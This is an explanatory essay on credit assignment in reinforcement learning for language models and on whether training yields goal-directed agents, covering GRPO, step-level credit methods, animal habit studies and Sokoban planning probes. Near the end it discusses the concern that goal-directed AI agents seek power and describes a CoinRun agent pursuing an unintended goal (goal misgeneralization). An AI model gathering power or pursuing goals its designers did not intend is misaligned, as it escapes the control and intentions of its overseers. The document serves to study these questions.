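Developers often train language models on a pass-or-fail reward at the end of a long episode. On a mathematics problem, for example, a program checks the finished answer and returns 1 if it is correct and 0 otherwise. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The model is the policy, each token it writes is an action, and the text so far is the state. Group-relative policy optimization (GRPO), one of the most widely used training methods, has no critic.

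### Group-relative policy optimization

GRPO, which Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024, makes the model attempt the same problem several times and compares the results. Mou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Successor Eligibility Traces for RLVR*, give the advantage of attempt i as

A_i = (R_i − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Every token in the attempt receives this number.

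Suppose the model makes eight attempts and two succeed. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Every token in a successful attempt therefore gets an advantage of 0.75/0.433, or about +1.73, and every token in a failed attempt gets −0.25/0.433, or about −0.58. The update makes the tokens in the successful attempts more likely and those in the failed attempts less likely.

This is REINFORCE with the group's average as the baseline, followed by a division. The average includes the attempt being judged, which a baseline shouldn't, but before the division this only shrinks every difference by an eighth. The division has a larger effect because it gives rare results more weight.

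| Successes out of eight | Credit per token of a success | Credit per token of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | no successes | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | no failures |

If all eight attempts succeed or all eight fail, the signal is zero because there is nothing to compare. Similarly, an overtrained rat presses so steadily that its behavior varies too little to show what pressing does. If a model solves a problem 90% of the time, 43% of its groups will give no signal, and if it solves the problem 99% of the time, 92% will give none. Training on a problem therefore largely stops once the model reliably passes, even if its solutions could still improve.

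GRPO has no recency weighting. The first token of a 20,000-token answer gets the same advantage as the last, whereas a trace with λ = 0.99 would give the first almost no credit. Length still affects credit in the version that Mou and colleagues describe, which averages the update over the tokens of each attempt. Each token in a failed attempt of 1,000 tokens is therefore penalized ten times as much as one in a failed attempt of 10,000.

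### Episode lengths and uniform credit

Zhang's survey gives rough figures for how many tokens share one reward. A school-level mathematics problem takes around 500 tokens, and a hard competition problem takes 10,000 to 30,000 or more. An agent that browses the web or repairs software works in turns, each with a call to the model and a response from the environment. Its episodes last 10 to 100 turns or more and often contain 100,000 to 500,000 tokens. In one software-repair experiment, episodes averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens.

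Uniform credit can work at these lengths because undeserved credit cancels on average, as it does in REINFORCE generally. Suppose four of the eight attempts include an irrelevant step, such as rereading the question, and two attempts succeed. There is a 57% chance that exactly one of the successes includes the step, and then the step's total credit is 1.73 − 3 × 0.58, or zero. There is a 21% chance that both do, for a total of +2.31, and a 21% chance that neither does, for −2.31. The average is zero, but in 43% of groups the update wrongly makes the step more or less likely.

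Training on more groups will correct such mistakes, but longer episodes have more steps that can be credited wrongly. Zhang points out that one wrong tool call at turn 3 receives the same penalty as dozens of correct actions after it. If that call causes a 64-turn attempt to fail, the update also makes the 63 sound turns less likely. Those penalties are offset only if similar turns appear in successful attempts, which may be rare. Attempts also diverge within a few sentences, so the model seldom encounters exactly the same state twice, and offsetting the penalties depends on the network generalizing across similar states.

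*Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* also criticizes GRPO for comparing every step with the average result from the start of the task. Suppose an agent begins with a 25% chance of success and reaches a state from which it succeeds 90% of the time. With credits of +1.73 for success and −0.58 for failure, any action in that state receives about +1.50 on average, even if it contributes nothing. But every other action in that state receives the same bonus, so the poor baseline adds noise without biasing the choice between actions.

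Mou and colleagues cite theoretical work by Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) suggesting that supervising every step is not statistically superior to supervising the outcome alone. If so, any advantage of finer credit would have to be practical, such as faster or more stable training.

### Learned critics and fresh continuations

A critic could in principle give each token its own advantage, but a critic for a language model is usually another large network. *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* gives memory use, unstable training and biased estimates as reasons not to use one. The paper also quotes earlier results for proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard policy-gradient method, used with a critic on two common tests, ALFWorld (household tasks described in text) and WebShop (a simulated online shop).

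With a 7-billion-parameter model, PPO succeeded on 80.4% of ALFWorld tasks and 68.7% of WebShop tasks, compared with 77.6% and 66.1% for GRPO. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, PPO did worse than GRPO on both, at 54.4% against 72.8% on ALFWorld and 51.5% against 56.8% on WebShop. These results suggest that adding a critic doesn't reliably help small models. The success rates don't show how accurate the critics were, because training can fail for other reasons even with a good critic.

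VinePPO, a method from 2024, replaced the critic's predictions with sampled estimates. According to *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), it estimates the value of an intermediate state by generating extra continuations from that state. If six of nine continuations succeed, the estimate is 0.67. A step's credit is the change in this estimate from before the step to after it.

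Estimating a state's value from fresh continuations sampled from the policy avoids a critic's generalization errors, but the estimate is noisy unless there are many continuations. With nine continuations from a state whose true value is 0.5, the standard error is 0.17. Distinguishing a state with value 0.5 from one with value 0.6 by three standard errors takes about 440 continuations from each. Mou and colleagues consider the procedure too cumbersome for large-scale training.

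The method suits mathematics, where the text so far is nearly the whole state and the model can resume from any point. Even there, feeding the same text back into a model may not exactly restore its internal state. Zhang cites Matteson (2026), who found that the mismatch adds noise to credit estimates, and recommends measuring this noise by repeating branches that should be identical.

### Comparing steps across attempts

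Several newer methods assign credit to individual steps using the attempts that GRPO already collects. The usual baseline is GiGPO, which Feng and colleagues published in 2025. It finds steps in different attempts where the agent saw exactly the same observation, such as the same page of search results, and compares how those attempts turned out. It then adds the result to the credit for the whole attempt.

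*Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, from March 2026, uses the model itself to assign credit to its actions. After an attempt, the program shows the model the successful final state and scores each action by the probability the model then assigns to it. Actions that score above the attempt's average get extra credit. The exact hindsight ratio would instead compare this probability with the one the model assigned before the outcome was known.

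This substitution can reward an action for being predictable. Suppose the model would open the fridge with probability 0.95 whether or not it was shown how the attempt ended. The true ratio is 1, so the action should get no credit. But if the average score in the attempt is 0.8, the approximate ratio is 1.19.

The method still raised success rates well above GRPO's. *GraphHCA*, from September 2026, assigns hindsight credit differently, by merging identical states from all the attempts into one graph and estimating the chance of success from each state. Steps in a failed attempt can then receive credit if they led to a promising state. The table shows results for 7-billion-parameter models, averaged over three training seeds.

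| Source of the comparison | Test | GRPO | GiGPO | New method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* | ALFWorld | 77.6% | 90.8% | 91.4% |
| *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* | WebShop | 66.1% | 72.8% | 73.8% |
| *GraphHCA* | ALFWorld | 73.4% | 93.8% | 96.9% |
| *GraphHCA* | WebShop | 75.4% | 82.0% | 82.4% |

The hindsight method's advantage over GiGPO is smaller than the variation between seeds. Its researchers also took the GRPO and GiGPO figures from earlier papers. That matters because GRPO's score on WebShop is 66.1% in one comparison and 75.4% in the other, a larger difference than the 7.7-point gain attributed to hindsight credit. If the baseline were 75.4%, the hindsight method would be slightly worse than GRPO. The ALFWorld gains are too large to dismiss on these grounds.

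A higher success rate doesn't show that a method credited the right steps. In the hindsight experiments, agents took about 5.8 steps per WebShop attempt, against 7.8 with GRPO, and a smaller share of their actions was redundant. But the researchers counted an action as redundant if it scored low under their own method, so the drop in redundant actions doesn't independently confirm that the credit was right. Smoothing the credit over neighbouring steps, which makes it less precise, raised success on ALFWorld from 91.4% to 96.9%. The researchers suggest that important decisions there may involve several consecutive actions.

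*GraphHCA* standardizes credit among the steps that leave the same state. If two attempts leave a state by different steps, one step gets +1 and the other −1, whether their chances of success are 0.51 and 0.50 or 0.9 and 0.1. The ranking may be right, but the amounts don't measure how much the choice mattered.

In one of its experiments, success on ALFWorld with the 1.5-billion-parameter model fell from 95.7% to 90.1% when each state was valued by its best observed continuation instead of the average over continuations. The average, like a value function, reflects what the policy actually does, so an agent seems to learn better from credit based on its present ability than from credit that assumes ideal play later.

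### Combining credit for the episode and the step

Comparisons between a few attempts are often too noisy to trust. In *AdaStep*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) treat this as an estimation problem and give a step's credit less weight when later events account for most of the variation in results. The weight depends on a ratio of signal to total variance. In the earlier game, the choice between a move that wins 80% of the time and one that wins 40% accounts for 0.04 of the result's total variance of 0.24. A ratio of this kind would be one-sixth, even though the better move doubles the chance of winning. They report consistent improvements on three agent tests without extra attempts or a critic.

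*Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning*, from September 2026, sets the mixture by how surprising each response was. The program averages the negative log-probability of the response's tokens and divides by the average for the whole attempt. This gives a score c, and the final credit is

A = (1 − w)·A_episode + w·A_step, with w = 0.5 + 0.25c, up to a maximum of 1

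A response of average surprise has c = 1, so step-level credit makes up 75% of its total credit. The researchers compared this rule with several alternatives on ALFWorld, using the same 1.5-billion-parameter model.

| Weighting rule | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Episode credit only | 85.94% |
| Step credit only | 84.60% |
| Fixed mixture, half each | 93.05% |
| Fixed mixture, 75% step credit | 92.41% |
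| Mixture set by surprise | 96.88% |
| The same rule with scores shuffled within each attempt | 88.54% |

This is a better design than comparing scores across papers. Mixing the two kinds of credit clearly beat using either alone. The evidence that surprise is the right guide is weaker. Each figure comes from evaluating a single trained model with three seeds, so the results don't show how much scores would vary if training were repeated. The researchers also evaluated the model every five updates and reported its best result, which came at update 275. At update 150 it had reached 92.19%.

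The shuffled version keeps each attempt's weights but assigns them to steps at random, which is meant to show that the weights must go to the right steps. Yet it did about four points worse than a fixed mixture with nearly the same average weight. Assigning the weights at random may hurt performance, or the two training runs may have differed by chance.

The researchers also checked which kinds of decisions receive high scores. They took two decisions from each of 32 attempts and sampled 32 new responses at each decision. At the more surprising decision of each pair, two responses led to different actions 17.9% of the time, compared with 10.4% at the other, a difference of 7.5 percentage points (95% interval 2.5 to 13.3). High scores therefore tend to mark places where the agent's choices vary. Those choices may not affect the result, since the agent may be choosing between two equally good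 routes. The paper's theoretical argument excludes this case by assuming that different actions differ in value.

### Eligibility traces without a critic

Mou and colleagues brought eligibility traces back into GRPO, partly because of clipping, a safety limit that GRPO inherits from PPO. Once a token's probability has changed by more than a set amount, here 20%, clipping stops the update from pushing it further in the same direction. With their method, S-trace, later tokens that remain within the limit can still pass credit back to the clipped token.

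S-trace gives this extra credit only to the 20% of tokens where the model was least certain what to write next. The credit shrinks by a factor of 0.9 with each token of distance, so the extra credit from a token 100 places later is practically zero.

Without a critic there are no TD errors for a trace to carry back, so Mou and colleagues use the attempt's overall advantage at every token instead. If clipping is inactive and the policy has barely changed, a selected token in the middle of an answer receives its own credit plus 0.9 times the next token's credit, 0.81 times the following one's, and so on. The total is about ten times the credit of an unselected token. S-trace therefore gives uncertain tokens more weight, but the trace adds no evidence about which of them led to success.

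The models trained on mathematics problems, and the main measure was pass@16, the share of problems that at least one of 16 attempts solves. Averaged over five tests, S-trace beat GRPO by 1.80 points with a 1.7-billion-parameter model and by 6.17 with a 4-billion-parameter one. It beat GRPO(λ), an earlier trace method, by 2.32 and 0.87 points respectively. On the smaller model, GRPO(λ) therefore scored 0.52 points lower than GRPO, which uses no traces.

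The 4-billion-parameter model scored 64.66% when S-trace selected uncertain tokens, 61.06% when it selected random tokens as a control, and about 58.5% with GRPO. About 2.6 points of the 6.2-point gain over GRPO therefore did not depend on selecting uncertain tokens.

Results for an 8-billion-parameter model were mixed. S-trace scored 56.55% on the 2025 edition of AIME, a mathematics competition, while GRPO scored 41.79%. On the 2024 edition, S-trace scored 58.61% and GRPO scored 69.58%. Each edition has only 30 problems, so three or four problems could account for either gap. Mou and colleagues did not test whether the tokens that received extra credit had caused the successes. They also limited training responses to 2,048 tokens, or 3,072 for the largest model, so the experiments provide little evidence about the much longer episodes in which uniform credit is a concern.

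### Checking the credit itself

*Self-Credit* (Yin, Yin and colleagues, October 2026) comes closer to testing the credit directly. It trained agents to answer difficult questions by searching a fixed collection of documents. When its context fills up, an agent writes a summary and cites the earlier turns that supplied important evidence. The program then compares similar turns across attempts. Turns cited in at least two successful attempts and no failed ones get extra positive credit, and turns cited in at least two failed attempts and no successful ones get an extra penalty. Turns cited in both kinds of attempt get no adjustment.

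The test had 83 questions, and the main results are averages over three seeds.

| Training method | 32 billion parameters | 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 33.3% | 27.7% |
| GiGPO | 38.2% | 26.1% |
| Summaries with uniform credit | 36.9% | 32.1% |
| Self-Credit | 47.0% | 40.6% |
| Self-Credit with random citations | 38.6% | 32.5% |
| Self-Credit without the extra penalty for repeated failures | 34.9% | 26.5% |

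The fairest comparison for Self-Credit is with the agents that wrote summaries but received uniform credit, because summaries help with long tasks under any credit rule. Self-Credit scored 10.1 and 8.5 points higher than those agents. With random citations, it did about as well as they did, which suggests that the choice of turns matters more here than the choice of tokens did for S-trace. One question is worth 1.2 points, so small differences in the table mean little.

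Step-level credit can also make training worse. GiGPO scored slightly lower than GRPO with the smaller model, and its agents never opened a document with the needed evidence. On GAIA, a set of research questions that the agents answered using the open web, a model scored 23.4% before training, 34.3% after GRPO and 13.3% after GiGPO. Identical observations may be too rare or too uninformative on such tasks for GiGPO's comparisons to help.

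The benchmark identifies the documents relevant to each question, which Yin and colleagues call gold documents, so they could check the citations. They compared the cited turns with the turns whose searches found a gold document and measured agreement with an F1 score, which is high only if the citations include most of the right turns and few wrong ones. With the larger model, Self-Credit scored 59.7%, compared with 43.1% for citing every turn and 32.8% for citing turns at random. For identifying the turns that opened gold documents, it scored 36.0%, below the 40.7% of an earlier method called ECHO. With the smaller model, Self-Credit had the highest score on both measures.

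This is stronger evidence about credit than a success rate, because the agent's final answer does not determine which turns found the documents. But a search that finds a relevant document may not be what caused a correct answer, since the next search might have found the same document anyway. A search that finds no gold document may also be essential because it rules out a false lead. Yin and colleagues also assume that turns contribute independently to the outcome, which Minsky thought would hold only for weak problem-solvers. When a question takes several searches, the second often depends on what the first one found.

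Replaying a turn with and without a change would measure its effect directly. Detecting a difference of 10 percentage points would take about 440 runs of each version. For a turn halfway through a 131,000-token episode, that comes to nearly 60 million tokens. Researchers could do this for a small sample of turns and check whether the credit a method assigns rises and falls with the measured effects.

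## Whether tighter credit makes an agent goal-directed

Even if a training method gave every action credit that matched its measured effect, the agent might not be goal-directed. It might not know what its actions bring about, or it might not respond to what that outcome is worth now. Much of the concern about advanced AI is about goal-directed agents, because an agent that pursues almost any goal over a long period has a reason to gather money, access and other forms of power, which help with most goals.

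If long episodes with one final reward produced only habits, there would be less to fear. One can build a case for this from the animal experiments. The version below is a reconstruction, not a particular author's argument:

- Animals develop goal-directed control only if they experience a tight link between an action and its outcome.
- A long episode with one final reward gives the agent only a loose link between most of its actions and that reward.
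- Neural networks trained by reinforcement learning resemble animals in this respect.
- Training on such episodes therefore produces habits.
- An agent that runs on habits doesn't pursue goals, so it has no reason to seek power.

The claim about animals has only partial support. A 20-second delay removed rats' sensitivity to devaluation, but rats on ratio schedules stayed goal-directed even after practice had probably left little correlation between pressing and food. The claim about episodes combines delay and noise with small effects. An accurate critic can largely remove the delay and noise, but the small effects come from the payoff rule. A small example shows that a tighter link between action and reward need not make an agent more goal-directed, which these objections alone do not show.

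### An exact critic and a spoiled reward

Suppose an agent starts each episode by pressing one of two levers. After 1,000 steps, the left lever always yields grain, worth 1, and the right lever always yields sugar, worth 0.8. With γ = 1, these rewards are also the exact action values. The agent stores the two values and presses the lever with the higher one.

The link between action and outcome is very tight here, because the press fully determines the food and an exact critic gives feedback on the press immediately. Suppose the agent then eats grain somewhere else and becomes ill, so that grain is worth nothing to it, and returns to the levers, which now deliver no food. Its stored numbers are still 1 and 0.8, because it hasn't pressed a lever since grain lost its value. It therefore presses left and fails the revaluation test.

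Daw, Niv and Dayan (2005), in *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control*, call this kind of storage caching. A cached value summarizes how much reward will follow an action but not what the reward is, and making the value more accurate doesn't add that information.

The agent can correct its values if the levers do deliver food. With complete returns and a step size of 0.5, one episode that ends in spoiled grain lowers the left lever's value to 0.5, and the agent switches to sugar. With one-step TD learning, the change moves back one step per episode, so the agent needs nearly 2,000 such episodes before it switches. Balleine and Dezfouli note in *Hierarchical Action Control* (2019) that even overtrained rats soon stop pressing if the lever delivers the devalued food, which is why the revaluation test withholds the food.

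To pass, the agent must store what each lever leads to separately from what that outcome is worth. One method, which Okitsu and Sakai describe as intermediate between cached values and a full model, is the successor representation. It stores M(s, s′), the expected (and usually discounted) number of future visits to state s′ from state s. The value of a state is then

v(s) = Σ M(s, s′)·r(s′)

where r(s′) is the current reward in state s′. When the reward for eating grain falls to 0, every value that depends on grain falls at once. Another method is to store the result of each single step and to chain these predictions together when choosing.

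The two methods behave differently after another kind of change, in which the routes behind the levers swap foods and the agent discovers this when someone places it halfway along each route. The table shows what agents with different kinds of knowledge do when they return to the levers after either change, before pressing again.

| What the agent stores | Choice after grain becomes worthless | Choice after the routes swap foods |
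|---|---|---|
| The value of each lever | Left (wrong) | Left (wrong) |
| The food each lever eventually leads to, and the worth of each food | Right | Left (wrong) |
| The result of each single step, and the worth of each food | Right | Right |

Balleine and Dezfouli require a goal-directed action to respond to both kinds of change, so an agent with a successor representation meets only part of their standard. *Predictive representations* (2024) describes a task for detecting such partial knowledge in people, with a learning phase, a relearning phase and a test.

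An agent with cached values can pass a revaluation test if its training included the change being tested. For example, if its state includes a signal that grain has gone bad, and it was trained both with and without that signal, it stores separate values for the left lever, 1 with good grain and 0 with bad. It then switches to sugar without representing that the left lever leads to grain. A revaluation test therefore shows that an agent represents the outcome only if the change is new to it. Neural networks are often trained on a huge variety of situations, so the change may not be new to them.

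### Are habits stored values?

Daw and colleagues identify habits with cached values. In their model, an animal also has a tree-search system, which predicts the consequences of possible actions step by step. Each system tracks the uncertainty of its estimates, and the one with less uncertainty controls the action.

In the simulation, a rat has to press a lever and then enter a food tray. Early in training, the tree search's estimates were more certain, because a new experience immediately changes its estimates for every earlier action, while the cache updates them gradually. With practice the cache's estimates caught up, but the tree search continued to make small errors at each step of looking ahead. The lever press is one step further from the food than the tray is, so the tree search's estimate for it contained more of this error. The cache therefore took control of the press, which became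 insensitive to devaluation, while the tree search kept control of entering the tray. When the simulated rat had two actions for two foods, it had less experience of each, and the tree search stayed in control throughout because it learns more from each experience. These results match the pattern in real rats, although the model wasn't meant to fit exact response rates.

On this theory, habits take over once stored values have become reliable. An accurate critic would therefore tend to produce habit rather than planning, the opposite of what the argument from habits assumes. The theory does suggest that early actions in a long episode are likely to become habitual, but because errors accumulate in a plan of a thousand steps, not because credit is loose. Daw and colleagues point out that programs commonly look ahead part of the way and use stored values for the rest. Okitsu and Sakai's simulated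 animal does this. If it looked four steps ahead in a 1,000-step episode, devaluing the final outcome would directly change its choices only in the last few steps.

In *Habits without Values*, Miller and colleagues model a habit system that strengthens whatever the animal does in a situation, whether or not a reward follows. This includes actions selected by goal-directed control, so an action the animal first chose to reach a goal can become a habit through repetition.

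In *Re-aligning models of habitual and goal-directed decision-making*, Miller, Ludvig and colleagues support this view with brain studies in which cached and model-based values largely share the same circuits, mostly the ones that goal-directed behaviour depends on. They suggest that both kinds of value belong to a single goal-directed system. In one of their simulations, action A earns a reward half the time and action B never does, until the probabilities swap after 1,000 trials. The goal-directed system soon learns that B is better, but the habit system keeps favouring A until the agent has chosen B consistently for some time.

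In this model, the link between action and reward affects how much weight each system gets. The weight on goal-directed control falls as habits strengthen, and it rises again when the reward rate for goal-directed choice diverges from the overall rate. These two rates would stay close on an interval schedule, which may be how the model reproduces the schedule effects that Miller and colleagues report.

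This theory gives the argument from habits more support, because repetition has more control over behavior when the link between action and reward is loose. But the rules that train networks on a final reward don't include such a habit system. If a choice has no effect on the return, REINFORCE leaves its probability unchanged on average, however often the agent makes it, whereas a repetition rule would strengthen the more common option. Language model pretraining is closer to repetition, because it makes a model more likely to write what people often write, whether or not those words achieved anything. If language models have such habits, they are more likely to come from pretraining than from a final reward.

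Evidence from people suggests that both theories may describe something real. In *Characterizing Human Habits in the Lab*, Nebe, Kretzschmar and colleagues (2024) varied how often participants made a response independently of how much it was worth. Responses that participants had made more often in training showed greater habit strength at test. This kind of habit had little relation to value-based measures of habit.

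The disagreement also affects how to interpret a failed revaluation test. An agent that acts on cached values fails the test, but Miller and colleagues wouldn't call its behavior habitual. Balleine and Dezfouli caution, more practically, that an animal may fail because it is confused, has forgotten the outcome, or can't combine what it knows about the action with what it now wants. Its goal-directed control would then be faulty, but it wouldn't have formed a habit.

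### Cues that fill the gap

A cue, such as a tone, that comes between a lever press and its food is an animal's nearest equivalent to a critic's immediate feedback. If such a cue restored sensitivity to devaluation when the food came long after the press, that would be evidence that learned values can make an action goal-directed.

There is reason to doubt that tighter credit would make an agent goal-directed. Daw and colleagues cite an experiment in which animals learned a new response to a stimulus even though the experimenters had already devalued the reward it predicted. The stimulus seems to have kept its own stored value. A bridging tone could likewise reward each press immediately without indicating whether the food is still worth having.

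Experiments in which a rat presses a lever, which delivers a food pellet, and then enters the food tray provide some indirect evidence. After extensive training, rats continued to press for devalued food but entered the tray less often, so delivering food right after each press did not keep the press goal-directed. This evidence is weak because the tray result was statistically significant only when the researchers pooled intact rats with two groups that had brain damage, and few other published studies have tested overtrained tray entries. Even if the result is sound, the press was further than the tray entry from the reward both in time and in planning steps, and either difference could explain the result equally well.

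*Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior* describes experiments by Thrailkill and colleagues in which a 30-second tone signalled when rats could earn pellets, on a random interval schedule of 30 seconds. The rats pressed 30 to 40 times a minute during the tone and at most about 10 times a minute without it. The experimenters paired the pellets with illness after 4, 22 or 66 sessions, and in every case the rats then pressed less in the test than control rats did. This is striking for a single lever on an interval schedule. Dickinson's correlation account might explain it, because pressing and food both rose when the tone started and fell when it stopped. But *Lever Insertion as a Salient Stimulus Promoting Insensitivity to Outcome Devaluation* reports that another conspicuous signal of available food had the opposite effect.

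None of these experiments used a cue to bridge a long delay, so they leave the question open. A direct test could compare three groups of rats whose food arrives immediately after a lever press, after 20 seconds of silence, or after 20 seconds of a tone. If the tone restored the rate of pressing but not the sensitivity to devaluation, the tone would carry a stored value. If it restored both, learned predictions would have helped these rats more than they helped the agent with the two levers.

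### What model-free training produces

Whatever the truth about rats, the argument also assumes that networks learn as rats do. In one simulation they do become less flexible with practice. Moskovitz, Miller and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified Theory of Dual-Process Control*, trained an agent made of two recurrent networks, which are networks with a memory of earlier steps. One network chooses the actions, and the other learns a simpler default policy. The agent maximizes

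E[R] − λ·[L(π₀) + L(π|π₀)]

Here λ is the weight on the penalties, not a trace parameter. L(π₀) measures the complexity of the default policy π₀, and L(π|π₀) measures how far the agent's policy π departs from it.

The agent first received rewards only for a particular action, then received them whatever it did. The longer the first phase lasted, the longer the agent kept taking that action after it stopped mattering. The default policy had gradually copied the rewarded action, and a penalty for departing from that policy then made the action hard to abandon. Removing the default network weakened the effect. The link between action and reward was tight throughout the first phase, so the inflexibility came from long practice combined with a penalty that many training methods lack. The experiment resembles a revaluation test but is not one, because it changed the action's effect rather than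 the reward's value, and it measured how fast the agent relearned while still receiving rewards.

Other networks become more flexible than the rule that trained them. The evidence comes from the two-step task, which *Competition and Cooperation Between Multiple Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Kool, Cushman and Gershman) explains with a story about space travel. A participant chooses one of two spaceships. Each ship usually flies to its own planet, but on 30% of trips it flies to the other ship's planet. There, the participant chooses between two aliens, each of which gives a reward with a probability that slowly changes.

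Suppose the participant takes the first ship, lands on the planet it rarely flies to, and wins a reward. A learner with cached values becomes more likely to take the first ship again, because that choice led to a reward. A learner with a model of the task becomes more likely to take the second ship, because that ship usually flies to the planet with the reward.

The network in *Learning to reinforcement learn* (2016) was trained on a version of this task with a model-free algorithm, but its choices followed the second pattern. *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* (2023) describes how Jane Wang and colleagues developed the idea into a theory of the prefrontal cortex in 2018. Slow changes to the network's weights during training produce a second, faster learning process in its activity, which can adapt to a new task of a familiar kind while the weights stay fixed.

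The behaviour doesn't prove that the network looks ahead, because a short list of rules would produce the same choices: repeat the ship after a reward on the usual planet, switch after a reward on the unusual one, and do the reverse when there is no reward. A network could learn these rules as a routine because training repeats the same situations thousands of times. Balleine and Dezfouli raise a similar concern about people, whose strategies on this task remain far from clear. But the result shows that a network trained with a model-free rule need not behave like a table of cached values. What it learns depends partly on which strategies bring more reward. Kool and colleagues found that planning brings no more reward than cached values on the original two-step task, and the network was trained on a version that rewards planning more.

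### Plans inside a Sokoban player

In the puzzle Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets but can't pull them, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable long before the end. *An investigation of model-free planning* (Guez, Mirza and colleagues, 2019) trained recurrent networks on Sokoban with standard model-free reinforcement learning. The networks have no built-in planning procedure, but they repeat their internal computation several times before each move. They solve more levels when given extra time to compute before they start, which suggests planning.

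Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for plans inside an agent's network. They trained the agent for 250 million steps on small boards with four boxes. They then trained simple classifiers, called probes, to predict from the network's activity at each square whether the agent would later push a box off that square, and in which direction. Other probes predicted the direction from which the agent would step onto each square. Both kinds did far better than probes given only the board.

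The predicted moves usually formed routes from boxes to targets. When Bush and colleagues made the agent wait for five steps, giving it 15 extra rounds of computation, the probes' predictions became more accurate, as expected if the agent was improving a plan. In some examples, routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. In others, the network seemed to start with an obvious route and then replace it with a longer one that worked.

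A network could contain such information without using it, so the researchers also changed the network's activity directly. They designed levels with a short and a long solution, and the agent normally took the short one. They then added the activity pattern for "never" along the short route and the pattern for the correct direction at the start of the long one. An attempt counted as a success only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. As a control, they used patterns from probes with random weights.

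| Network layer | Agent's own route: learned patterns | Agent's own route: random patterns | Route of a box: learned patterns | Route of a box: random patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Results for the random patterns varied widely, with standard deviations of up to 38 percentage points over five sets, and the 200 levels of each type were rotations and reflections of only 25 designs. Even so, the learned patterns worked much more often than the random ones in nearly every comparison. In the examples that Bush and colleagues show, the network's plan for the rest of the level changed along with the agent's behaviour. They describe their results as the first evidence from inside a network that a model-free agent can learn to plan.

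Other work on similar networks supports this conclusion. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) found that extra thinking time began to help within 70 million training steps. The benefit then grew on hard levels and shrank on medium ones. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) describes the mechanism and locates the plan in particular channels of the network's memory.

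The network in the 2024 study trained with a critic, so stored values helped produce its planning. Planning probably developed because Sokoban levels vary too much for the network to memorize a response to each position. Sokoban agents usually also get a small reward for each box they place, so these agents don't show that a single final reward would have been enough to produce planning.

A plan doesn't by itself make an agent goal-directed in the psychologists' sense. The interventions changed the agent's route to its outcome but left the value of that outcome unchanged. If covering one of the targets became harmful, the network might have no way to represent the change, in which case it would still plan to push a box there.

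### The coin at the end of the level

The video game CoinRun shows how an agent can learn efficiently from a final reward without learning to seek what the designer rewarded. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced the game. The character starts at the far left of a level, and a coin lies at the far right, beyond obstacles. The only reward comes from collecting the coin, which ends the level.

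*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) trained an agent on such levels and then put the coin somewhere else. The agent mostly ignored it and ran to the end of the level. The paper calls this goal misgeneralization, meaning that the agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them for something the designer didn't intend. An agent that had learned to find cheese in the top right corner of a maze likewise went to that corner when the cheese was elsewhere.

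Better credit assignment would not have prevented this. In training, every step towards the end of the level was also a step towards the coin, so an exact critic would give each step the same TD error whether the agent was learning to seek the coin or the end of the level. Credit assignment can identify which actions lead to reward, but when two features of the outcome always occur together, it can't identify which one the reward depends on.

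Varying the levels does help. In the 2021 experiments, the agent became less likely to ignore the coin as the coin was placed randomly in more of its training levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that placing the coin anywhere in the last 20% of each training level was enough for the agent to find it anywhere in new levels. The final reward was the same as before, but running to the end no longer guaranteed it.

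*CoinRun* (2023) doesn't establish that the original agent had the goal of reaching the end of the level. With the coin moved, a standard agent still collected it in 59.13% of levels, while a program that only chose at random between moving right and jumping or dropping to the right collected it in 55.50%. The agent's small advantage may come from avoiding monsters and lava, so the number of coins doesn't show whether it seeks the end of the level or has learned a routine of going right. Testing it on levels that end on the left would help to distinguish these explanations.

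Moving the coin changes what the agent's actions bring about, so it tests one half of the psychologists' definition. The agent fails this test with respect to the coin. Its behaviour might still be directed at some other goal, but a researcher has to guess that goal before testing for it.

### Long tasks

Recent AI systems complete much longer tasks than these games require. METR, an organization that tests AI systems, reports a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. This measures the model's success at long tasks, but it doesn't show whether the model plans or pursues goals.

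An agent with accurate cached values can finish a 1,000-step task by choosing the highest-valued action in each state, without predicting anything beyond the present step. It can also recover from mistakes if its values are accurate for the states they lead to. Longer tasks mainly make reliability more important. If any mistake is fatal, raising the agent's accuracy per step from 99.9% to 99.99% raises its completion rate on 1,000-step tasks from 37% to 90%, even if it looks no further ahead.

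Varied behaviour doesn't prove that an agent is goal-directed either. In *Habits and goals in synergy* (2023), a simulated agent learned a habit of escaping through either of two exits, and random activity in its network determined which one it took. An observer could easily think it was weighing up the exits. *Generative Embodied Multiple Behavior Control Systems for Human-like Agents* (2026) notes more generally that the same action can come from goals, habits or both, so its source is hard to infer from behaviour alone.

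Success on an unfamiliar task is better evidence of planning, because the agent can't have practised the whole solution. It still isn't conclusive, since an agent can combine familiar routines in a new order. Comparing the same agent's behaviour before and after a change that makes its usual actions pointless is more informative.

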